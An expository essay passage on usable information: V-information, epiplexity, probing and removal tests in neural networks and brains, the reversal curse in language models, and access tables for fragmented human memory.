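|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even | w₀ |
| 0 | 1 | odd | w₀ + w₂ |
| 1 | 0 | odd | w₀ + w₁ |
| 1 | 1 | even | w₀ + w₁ + w₂ |

The reader wants high scores for the two odd sums and low scores for the two even ones. But the scores for the odd sums add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores for the even sums, so both have the same average, m. The log loss is log₂(1 + e^s) when the sum is even and log₂(1 + e^−s) when it is odd. Both curves bend upwards, so the average loss on each kind of sum is at least the loss at the average score. Over all four pairs, then,

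expected loss ≥ ½ log₂(1 + e^m) + ½ log₂(1 + e^−m) ≥ 1 bit

The reader can do no better than set every weight to zero and predict 50 per cent each time. The log loss is then 1 bit per prediction, the same as with no record, so the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now suppose C replaces A's answer with its own and B's answer with a 0. The reader's rules are the same as before. With w₀ = −10 and w₁ = 20, the reader is almost certain of the right answer every time, and the loss is below 0.0001 bits. Larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, so the V-information is now 1 bit, equal to the mutual information, which has not changed.

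### Processing, encryption and one-way functions

The data-processing inequality states that if a process makes Z from X, with no further contact with Y, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The inequality holds because anyone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from Z. X and Z together therefore share exactly I(X;Y) with Y, and Z alone cannot share more than the two together. V-information does not obey the inequality, since C raised it from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues describe this as invalidating the inequality, while Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) reply in *Data Checklist* that nothing is violated because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and no similar theorem holds for V-information.

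This explains how a computer can gain by turning its recording into a model, which mutual information could not. But V-information depends on the code. Suppose C overwrites only A's output. No information is lost, because anyone can recover A's output from B's and C's. Yet a logistic reader can no longer tell whether the first number was odd, though it can now tell whether the sum was, which it couldn't before.

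Encryption is the extreme case. RSA is a cipher with a public key for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. With unlimited computing power, anyone who has the public key could work out the message from the encrypted text. The message and the encrypted text therefore have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, such as an opponent's plans. But the encrypted text has almost no V-information about those plans for a reader whose rules can handle ordinary language but cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the text provides that V-information. With a one-time pad, no amount of computing would recover anything from the encrypted message alone. If Floridi's messenger has a text encrypted with RSA, she carries plenty of mutual information but almost no V-information for a reader like her.

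Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), but V-information need not be. Cryptographers believe that some functions are one-way, meaning they are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For instance, multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A rule runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If V is the set of all such rules and h is one-way, the V-information from X to h(X) is far greater than the V-information from h(X) to X.

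With no limit on V, the measure becomes mutual information again. A rule's expected loss is the true conditional entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its probabilities from the true ones, the same penalty that Kelly's gambler pays for betting in the wrong proportions. Write D₀ for the smallest divergence that V allows without the record, and D₁ for the smallest with it. Then

I_V(X → Y) = I(X;Y) + D₀ − D₁

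An unlimited family contains the true probabilities, so both divergences are zero. For the logistic reader of A and B, D₀ is 0 and D₁ is 1 bit, which cancels the mutual information.

Zhang and colleagues write that a limited reader's usable information is less than the mutual information, but the formula guarantees this only if the reader can get the overall frequencies right without the record, so that D₀ is zero. Suppose an overconfident reader predicting a fair coin flip can only be 99 per cent sure of heads or 99 per cent sure of tails. Without a record, this reader loses about 3.33 bits on average. With an accurate one, the loss is about 0.01 bits. The V-information is therefore about 3.3 bits, although the mutual information is only 1 bit. Teaching the reader to say "50 per cent" when it has no record would improve its predictions but reduce the V-information to about 1 bit, so more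 V-information doesn't always mean a better reader.

### Where the goal comes in

In V-information, the choice of Y specifies the goal. The output of A and B gives a logistic reader 1 bit about the first number and none about the sum, so we can't judge how accessible the output is without saying what the reader wants to know.

The goal also affects how much a reader can extract through the choice of loss. Suppose the logistic reader of A and B only has to name the more likely parity, and gets one point for each correct answer. With w₀ = −1 and w₁ = w₂ = 2, the score is negative for the values 0, 0 and positive for the rest, so the reader calls the first even and the others odd. It is right three times out of four, against two out of four without seeing A and B. The same rules that extracted 0 bits therefore raise the chance of success by 0.25. A gambler limited to these rules could never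 make money from A and B at even odds, because the one confident mistake costs as much as the correct answers earn.

The value of information has the same form as V-information, but it allows any payoff and assumes an unlimited reader. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) varies both the payoff and the reader's limits, defining its gaps for a general loss. Log loss exactly matches some goals. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) prove that if a decision-maker's utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, changing the surroundings to maximise V-information also maximises the highest expected utility the decision-maker can achieve. Other goals need their own loss. Under log loss, the blue light would keep its high score even though it helped nobody win, because V-information with an unlimited reader is mutual information.

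The definition covers the reader's prediction but no action beyond it, so a passenger locked in a cabin may extract as much from a chart as the helmsman does, even though the passenger can't steer the ship.

### Who decides what the reader can do

One objection is that the analyst chooses V, and so determines the answer. The parity machine shows how sensitive the result can be to that choice. Suppose a reader separates the four pairs with a single straight line and assigns the same probability of an odd sum to every pair on a given side. This reader can put the pair 0, 0 on one side, where the sum is certainly even, and the other three on the other side, where it is odd two times in three. The V-information is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.31 bits. The logistic reader also uses a weighted sum of the inputs but gets 0 bits, while a reader who can compare A with B gets the whole bit.

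Xu and colleagues reply that V-information is explicit about its assumptions "as a feature instead of a bug". This is a fair answer to someone who prefers mutual information because it seems free of assumptions, since mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. It is also fair when the question is about a particular reader whose abilities the analyst can investigate. It doesn't help with Flint's original problem, where the investigator would have to find out from the physics which rules the region can carry out.

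Choosing the wrong V can matter in practice. Xu and colleagues tested methods that remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from data about people by ensuring that a given family of neural networks cannot predict it. On three standard datasets, the methods worked well against the family used in training but failed against others. Still, different readers often give similar results. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) compared several language models on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Correlations between the models' scores for individual examples were above 0.8. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlations were only between 0.40 and 0.65.

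Limiting V also makes V-information easier to estimate. Estimates of mutual information are unreliable when the data have many dimensions. For V-information, Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from a sample is probably close to the true value, provided that the rules' log losses stay within fixed bounds. The possible error grows with the richness of V, which they measure by how well its rules can fit random noise, and typically halves when the sample size quadruples. In one experiment, they tried to recover the order of frames from videos of two digits moving deterministically around a screen. Mutual information cannot reveal the order because it is the same for every pair of frames. Using V-information with a neural network as the reader, they recovered the order when frames were fewer than nine steps apart.

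The definition takes the best rule in V, which may not be the one a system uses. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, describes two systems that have the same 1 bit of V-information, although one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. The same gap between the best rule and the one used arises in probing experiments, which train a small reader on the internal states of a neural network. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* sorts failures by what would fix them. A communication-limited receiver, such as a parity machine without B, needs a better record. A family-limited one, such as a logistic reader who has A and B, needs a richer interface or set of rules. A deployment-limited one, such as the player who can read the notebook but opens the next door, needs better training or calibration.

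The same distinction helps with the video of the coast. A single family only shows whether the navigator can extract the coastline, but one could use a series of families that allow an hour's calculation, a day's, or a year's, and find the shortest time that lets the navigator extract enough of it. The map would need much less time than the video. This would supply the measure of work that the definition based on the helmsman lacked.

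### Single records and pairs of readers

V-information is an average, but Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a score for a single case, pointwise V-information. If g is the best rule without the record and g′ the best rule with it, then

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

When the notebook that is right 70 per cent of the time names the correct door, a reader who trusts it to that degree raises the probability of that door from 0.25 to 0.7, a score of log₂ 2.8, or about 1.49 bits. When the notebook is wrong, the probability of the correct door falls to 0.1, a score of about −1.32 bits. The average is the 0.64 bits that Kelly's gambler earned from it. A negative score means that the reader would have done better to ignore the record in that case. The sentence "Cynthia chewed", which the CoLA dataset labels ungrammatical, has one of the lowest scores in the dataset, at −3.51 bits.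 The language model BERT gave that label about 11 times less probability after reading the sentence than before. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences turned out to have the wrong label.

The pointwise score still depends on a distribution. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" would score differently as a restaurant review than as a film review, even for the same reader. Flint's investigator therefore can't use the score to measure knowledge from a single snapshot.

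John Hewitt and colleagues proposed a conditional version in 2021, which measures what a record adds to something the reader already has. Zhang and colleagues give it as

I_V(X → Y | Z) = H_V(Y|Z) − H_V(Y|Z and X)

where Z is some feature of X. In the parity machine, B's output alone has no mutual information with the parity of the sum, but it adds 1 bit for an unlimited reader who already has A's. It adds nothing for the logistic reader. In *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), the same idea measures how much a written text improves forecasts from a series of numbers, by comparing the share of the variation that a linear model explains with and without the text. The paper notes that the result depends by construction on how the text has been turned into numbers.

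A record can become more informative to one reader while staying much the same for another. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had one language model decide which products to select, then trained another to predict those decisions from the listings. After the release of ChatGPT, machine-usable information about the decisions rose by 0.143 bits, over 40 per cent of the greatest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information they could use. The data are observational, so they don't establish that sellers adapted their listings to machines.

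Whether two records count as alike also depends on the reader. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), two internal representations in neural networks may look different to a reader with rigid rules and identical to a more flexible one. For an unlimited reader, the parity machine's outputs before and after C overwrites A's are interchangeable, but the logistic reader can answer different questions from each.

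### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that V-entropy limits the time a reader takes to apply a rule but not the time needed to find it, so the best rule in V may be one that no realistic training would find. They also want to measure what a limited observer learns from data, whereas V-entropy measures only what remains unpredictable.

Their proposal considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. It picks the program P* that minimises

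length of P in bits + E[−log₂ P(X)]

The first term measures the complexity of the observer's model, and the second is the log loss again. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), and the expected log loss of P* is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to the observer. A long string of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("give every string the same probability") describes it as well as possible. A string that repeats 01 endlessly has little of either.

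Shannon entropy and time-bounded entropy differ on the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the generator stretches 256 random bits to a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the string, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant. They also complain that Xu and colleagues never explicitly proved that V-entropy can violate the data-processing inequality or the symmetry of information. The parity machine is a counterexample to the inequality for V-entropy, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the symmetry fails for their own time-bounded entropy if one-way permutations (one-way functions that only rearrange their possible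 inputs) exist.

To see epiplexity in practice, researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under rule 15, the models soon learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the results from random ones. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they picked up more structure, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, and an observer with enough time could apply any of them step by step.

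An observer without that time has to find shortcuts. In the Game of Life, it could learn to recognise gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and to predict what happens when they collide, even though gliders aren't part of the game's rule. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but a further experiment with rule 54 supports the idea. With more computation, the models at first learned more structure. Past a certain point, a model that worked through the steps one by one became the better choice, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. A good model of the world may therefore contain more than the shortest description of it, because the extra content saves computation.

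Epiplexity has no variable Y for the goal. Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure an observer learns may or may not matter to a given task. They trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others with the final position first. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had seen the final position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

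## Testing whether stored information is used

An engineer who can work out the track from the hard drive in Flint's go-kart has not shown that the kart uses the recording. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode what an animal is looking at from its neural activity, and so do computer scientists when they decode facts from inside a neural network. To find out whether the system uses the information, they have to connect that information to what the system does.

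### Intersection information

In a typical experiment, an animal perceives one of two stimuli and reports which it was, for example by turning left or right. Call the stimulus S, the activity of some of the animal's neurons R, and its choice C. If the mutual information I(S;R) is above zero, the activity carries information about the stimulus, and if I(R;C) is above zero, it carries information about the choice. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues point out in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (2017) that both can be true even if the activity doesn't help the animal tell the stimuli apart.

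In one thought experiment, two neurons both fire earlier when an animal sees green than when it sees blue, so the sum of their firing times indicates the colour. But the part of the brain that makes the choice has no information about when the stimulus appeared. It can only compare the two firing times with each other, and which neuron fires first doesn't depend on the colour. An experimenter could predict both the colour and the choice from the two firing times, even though the animal would only be guessing.

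Panzeri and colleagues test whether an animal is more likely to choose correctly on trials when the stimulus can be decoded correctly from its neurons. Suppose a decoder identifies the stimulus correctly on 80 per cent of trials, and the animal chooses correctly on 75 per cent. If the two are unrelated, both will be correct on about 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of trials. A higher figure suggests that the animal relies on these neurons. However, the result depends on the choice of decoder, and the decoder may not read the neurons the way the brain does.

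Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, avoid the decoder by measuring intersection information in bits. They start from partial information decomposition, a method of dividing up what two variables reveal about a third. Some of this information is available from either variable, some from only one of them, and some only from both together. The part about C that is available from either S or R is

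SI(C:{S;R}) = highest value of I(S;R) − I(S;R|C)

Here I(S;R|C) is the mutual information between S and R when C is already known. The highest value is over all joint distributions that preserve the actual relation between S and C and the actual relation between R and C. Intersection information is then

I_II(S;R;C) = the smaller of SI(C:{S;R}) and SI(S:{R;C})

The second term is needed because two independent variables can share information about a third. Suppose an animal responds only when a light is on and the animal is alert, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Neurons that register alertness carry no information about the light. But the light and alertness are equally informative about the response, and the first term is about 0.31 bits. The second term is 0, so the intersection information is also 0, as it should be. Intersection information never exceeds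 I(S;R), I(R;C) or I(S;C).

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 cells in the touch area of rats' brains, using recordings of rats that were telling textures apart with their whiskers. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and neuroscientists disagreed about whether the brain uses the exact timing of spikes or only their rate. The researchers gave each trial one score for timing and another for rate, and designed the timing score so that it contained no information about the rate. The rats were right 76.9 per cent of the time. Their mistakes were useful because, if a rat never made any, its choice would always match the texture and nobody could separate information about one from information about the other. The averages, in thousandths of a bit, were:

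| | About the texture | About the choice | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike timing | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| Spike rate | 8.5 | 3 | 3 |

Spike timing and spike rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture, so decoding the texture would not have shown which the rat relied on more. Intersection information was more than twice as high for timing as for rate. Pica and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of the texture information in spike timing informed the choice, compared with 30 per cent for rate.

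This is still a correlation. Suppose a neural signal indicates which of two equally likely stimuli is present and is right 80 per cent of the time. The animal ignores it and relies on other neurons, which make it right 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The comparison of single trials gives 60 per cent, which is correctly no higher than the rate expected by chance from independent errors. But the measure in bits gives about 0.07, because the signal and the choice both depend on the stimulus. If the ignored signal had the same errors as the one the animal uses, the comparison of single trials would also wrongly suggest that the animal uses it. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish neurons that cause a choice from neurons that only correlate with the cause.

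### Intervening on neurons

Researchers can separate these cases by controlling the neurons directly. If the experimenter chooses the pattern of activity, the pattern no longer depends on the stimulus or on other neurons, so any relation between it and the animal's choice must arise because the pattern affects the choice. This is much like a scrambled comparison, with the neurons as the record.

Panzeri and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Connor and colleagues (2013), in which mice felt for a pole with their whiskers and reported its location by licking or not licking. Both the rate and the timing of spikes in the mice's touch neurons carried information about the pole and about the choice. The researchers then activated these neurons as the whiskers moved, using optogenetics, a technique in which neurons are genetically modified to respond to light. The mice licked more often on trials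 where they should not have, as if they felt a pole that was not there. Adding information to the timing of the spikes did not strengthen the illusion, so the mice seem to have used the rate but not the extra information in the timing in this task. The rats may still have used timing to recognise textures, which is a different task.

An intervention can also fail to reveal information that an animal uses. In the rats, even neighbouring neurons differed greatly in how the timing of their spikes depended on the texture. A wide beam of light would make them all fire together and remove those differences, so a beam that had no effect on the rats' choices would not show that the rats ignore timing. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a strong artificial pattern may change an animal's behaviour even though its brain rarely produces that pattern naturally. Panzeri and colleagues recommend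 weighting each pattern by how often it occurs in normal perception, which requires recordings as well as interventions.

### Probing and removal in neural networks

Researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network, which makes decoding much easier than in a brain. In probing, they train a small model, called a probe, to predict some property from the network's internal states. If the probe succeeds, the information can be extracted, but the network may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier findings that illustrate the difference between extracting information and using it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that a probe can do well even when its labels are meaningless, and Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found that networks encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

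Elazar and colleagues instead removed a property and observed whether the network's behaviour changed. They studied the language model BERT, whose internal state for each word is a list of 768 numbers, or a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the internal states.
2. Remove the directions in the space that the classifier relies on, so that states no longer differ along them.
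3. Train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until a new one can do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered states to the layer that predicts words, and measure how often it is right.

Removing anything from the states might do harm, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, a high figure because it could see the words it had to predict. All the results below are percentages, except the number of directions:

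| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT was using it. Many of BERT's mistakes also fit this, since it began to put nouns and verbs where words like "and" or "of" belonged. A probe could find the boundaries of phrases 83 to 85 per cent of the time, against about 59 per cent for guessing, but removing information about them did no harm. Across the properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between the probe's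 accuracy and the damage from removal.

### Facts that a language model cannot produce

A language model may reproduce a stored fact after one prompt but not after another. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the researchers invented the people and trained the models from scratch, they knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

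They first trained models on one biography per person, then on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half. The models had memorised the biographies, but their accuracy on the new questions could be as low as zero, even for simple facts like a place of birth. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. But the models answered much better when the original training included several differently worded biographies of each person or put the sentences in a different order.

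Probes suggested that varied biographies helped because they changed where the model stored each person's details. With varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could read the details from the model's internal state at the person's name, which a question also contains. With only one version, the details were spread across the other words of the biography. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone would provide, because when the researchers changed the training, the probe's results and the model's answers changed together. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved the answers about everyone else, whose own biographies had stayed the same. When the first stage of training already included questions about half of the people, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6 per cent, even with only one biography per person.

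Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that the order of a sentence can have a similar effect. They trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, on 30 invented facts that began with a name, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 that began with a description. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but always in the same order. Given a description, the largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time if the training sentences had begun with the description, and never if they had begun with the name. In the second case, the probability it assigned to the right name was not detectably higher than the probability it assigned to a random one.

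Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot explain the difference between the two directions. Language models can reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt but have trouble when they must recall the fact from training, so an inability to reason does not explain the difference either. Berglund and colleagues caution that they cannot directly test whether a model has inferred the reversed fact, because language models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true.

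They also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This comparison is less reliable because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have made it avoid discussing private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that kind of training showed the same pattern.

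Later work showed that the problem depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0 per cent for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. The 2023 scores therefore describe particular models and training methods, and may not apply to current models.

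A model may also fail to produce an answer that a probe can recognise from its internal states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring possible answers:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a score that ranks five of them correctly gives K = 5/6. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its outputs, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

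The researchers tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the external scores, though the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

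A program that chose the sampled answer with the highest internal score was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than the model's usual method of answering. The information was therefore accessible to a system that included the probe, but a removal test would be needed to show whether the model itself uses it. The comparison with external scores somewhat favours the probe, which learned from about 2,000 other questions with marked answers, while the external scores had no such training. The researchers also did not try every possible external score, although their definition requires this. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2025, so the size of the gap in the largest models of 2026 is still unknown.

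### Excess damage and null results

Removal tests can also mislead, because the removal may take out other information the model uses. Removing grammatical relations from BERT reduced the accuracy of its word prediction from 94 to 7 per cent, but the method removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing as many random ones reduced accuracy to 12 per cent. Most of the damage would therefore have occurred whichever directions the researchers had chosen. They also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its final layer. This fully restored accuracy after the removal of parts of speech, but after the removal of grammatical relations accuracy reached only 74 per cent, so that removal must have taken other useful information as well.

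A removal method can also remove too little. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than they were without the removal. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and the later layers could reconstruct much of that information from what was left. Stalnaker's parity machine is an extreme case. A logistic reader extracts 0 bits about the parity of the sum from A and B, so a method that removed only what this reader can extract would remove nothing, and C could still compute the parity.

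If information is successfully removed and nothing changes, this shows only that the system did not need it for the task tested. Elazar and colleagues repeated their test with the words hidden, so that BERT had to work them out from the rest of the sentence. It now predicted 57.7 per cent correctly. Removing information about where phrases start or end reduced this to 56.9 or 56.2 per cent respectively, slightly larger drops than removing random directions caused. Information about phrase boundaries, which made no difference when BERT could see the word, may therefore have helped a little when it could not. The choice of task would matter much more for a model that had memorised Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies but could not answer questions about them. Deleting the biographies would hardly change its answers but would stop it from reciting them.

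## Information available for one purpose and not for another

A language model that can recite a biography but cannot answer questions about it has information that it can use in one situation but not in another. People are often in the same position. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that to explain what someone does, we need to know both what information they have and the conditions under which they can use each piece of it. By "accessible" they mean immediately available for a given purpose. Unlike Dretske, they count false information as information.

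### The phone book and the neighbour

In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which have the same listings as ordinary ones but are sorted by number instead of name. A hacker who had only a phone number could look up the name, then ring and use it to gain the person's confidence. Anyone could work out either book from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything else. In an ordinary directory of 100,000 people, someone who knows the name can find the number in at most 17 steps by repeatedly halving the part left to search, but someone who knows only the number has to read about 50,000 listings on average to find the name. With time to check only 20 listings, that person would find the name one time in 5,000. Elga and Rayo note that database designers face this problem constantly, because arranging information for one purpose often makes it harder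 to use for another.

Human memory can be just as one-sided. In another of their examples, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he struggles and can't produce it. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through the door. GPT-3 had similar trouble producing a name from a description when it had learned the fact with the name first.

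Another example is a puzzle that asks for an English word ending in "mt". Many people cannot answer at once, although they know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have thought they already knew that. According to Elga and Rayo, when someone solves the puzzle, information that the solver already had becomes accessible for a new purpose. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that some philosophers would say the solver also learns something new.

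### Two memory experiments

In experiments, psychologists have separated having information from being able to use it. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone (1966) gave high-school students lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to remember. The words were grouped into categories of one, two or four words, and the students heard each category's name along with its words. Some students then wrote down as many words as they could without help (free recall), while others did so with the category names in front of them (cued recall). The students with the names recalled more words, and their advantage was greatest for long lists with few words per category.

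Both groups had learned the words in the same way, so the students without cues had presumably stored about as many. Tulving and Pearlstone described the words these students missed as available but not accessible. (Elga and Rayo use "available" differently, for information the agent can use.) The category names mainly helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed. Once a student had recalled something from a category, the name made little difference to how many of its words they recalled. Some of the advantage may have come from guessing, since a category's name suggests likely words even to someone who has forgotten the list.

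Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977) varied the way people studied the words as well as the test. Participants heard a sentence with a gap, then a word, and decided whether the word fitted. Some sentences concerned meaning, such as "The ____ had a silver engine", followed by "train". Others concerned sound, such as "____ rhymes with legal", followed by "eagle". In a standard test, participants then had to recognise the words they had heard. In a rhyming test, they had to recognise words that rhymed with the ones they had heard. For words that had fitted their sentences, the success rates were roughly as follows, in per cent:

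| | Standard test | Rhyming test |
|---|---|---|
| Studied for meaning | 84 | 33 |
| Studied for sound | 63 | 49 |

Studying for meaning worked better by 21 points in one test and worse by 16 in the other. No single measure of how well people had stored the words can account for both results. Guessing does not explain the reversal either, because each comparison is between words in the same test.

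### Building an access table

Elga and Rayo represent such differences with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, a situation in which the agent has a choice, with the information the agent can use in it. In the first row of Jack's table, somebody gives him a name and asks for the apartment, and he can use the information that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. When somebody gives him the apartment and asks for the name, he has no relevant information he can use. We could add a row for the question whether the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden. Jack would probably say yes at once, because the question supplies the name he was missing.

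| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Has a name, needs the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Has an apartment, needs the name | Nothing relevant |
| Has both, needs to say whether they match | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |

To predict what Jack will do, we also need to know what he wants. Suppose he is at the door of 23-H and would like to greet his neighbour by name. Using the right name is worth 1 to him, a wrong name is worth −2, and a plain "hello" is worth 0. If he considers 20 names equally likely, the expected value of trying one is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.85, so he says "hello". If he then notices a parcel addressed to Beatrice Ogden, he remembers that she lives there and greets her by name, which is now worth 1. A different row applies, although his desires have stayed the same.

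In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give each condition c its own probability function, P_c. Their general rule is that an agent in c should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to P_c. For an agent with only one condition, this is ordinary decision theory.

The rule affects the value of information. In one example, Dr Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before Professor Moriarty sets off a bomb, and the answer is on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously read the note, but standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats him as already certain of the answer and the note as worthless. If the row for his situation instead gives two answers equal probability, the note raises his chance of survival from 0.5 to 1.

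An agent's table can include information that the agent has not stored explicitly. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh: a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller has it in stock or prints it on demand. The table also doesn't specify how the agent's mind works, so two creatures with very different brains could have the same one. This would have suited Flint, who wanted to examine unfamiliar machines, except that the table takes for granted what counts as a choice and what the agent wants.

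### Conditions and goals

An elicitation condition is the situation in which the agent has to act. Elga and Rayo write that it is sometimes convenient to think of these conditions as purposes, but they differ from goals because a goal predicate is a condition that the outcome either meets or fails. Two people with the same goal may differ in what information they can use. For example, two people who know how to spell "dreamt" may both be trying to complete the crossword entry "_ _ _ _ m t", but only one fills in the missing letters.

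Conversely, Jack can use the apartment number whenever somebody asks where Beatrice Ogden lives, whatever his goal. He can give the right number to help her friend, and he needs to know it to be sure of giving a wrong one to mislead a burglar.

We therefore have to specify both the condition and the goal when we apply the scrambled comparison to Jack. Suppose the building has 100 apartments and we replace the number in his memory with one drawn at random. If he has a letter for Beatrice Ogden and his goal is to deliver it, his chance of success falls from 1 to 0.01, so the gain from his memory is 0.99. If his goal is to mislead the burglar, his chance falls only from 1 to 0.99, so the gain is 0.01, because someone who knew nothing would rarely give the right number. If he is at her door and his goal is to greet her by name, he fails with either memory, so the gain is 0.

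### Why a list of beliefs is not enough

A simple list of Jack's beliefs does not predict how he does on two exams that Elga and Rayo describe, each with one question. In one exam, Jack has to complete "The person in apartment ____ is named 'Beatrice Ogden'", and he passes. In the other, he has to complete "The person in apartment 23-H is named '____'", and he fails. If he believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we should expect him to pass both exams, and if he doesn't, we should expect him to fail both.

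Saying that Jack believes it when he faces one exam but not the other makes belief relative to an elicitation condition, as the table already does. If we say instead that he has no belief about 23-H until the right question prompts one, something about him must still explain why he answers that question so quickly, unless we leave his memories out of his state of mind. Including them means specifying which questions bring back which memories, which again amounts to an access table. Elga and Rayo conclude that it is hard to see how to avoid some such indexing. Their argument is convincing about what we need to predict Jack's answers, but it does not show that his beliefs are divided, because a single store with a one-way index, like a phone book, would produce the same pattern.

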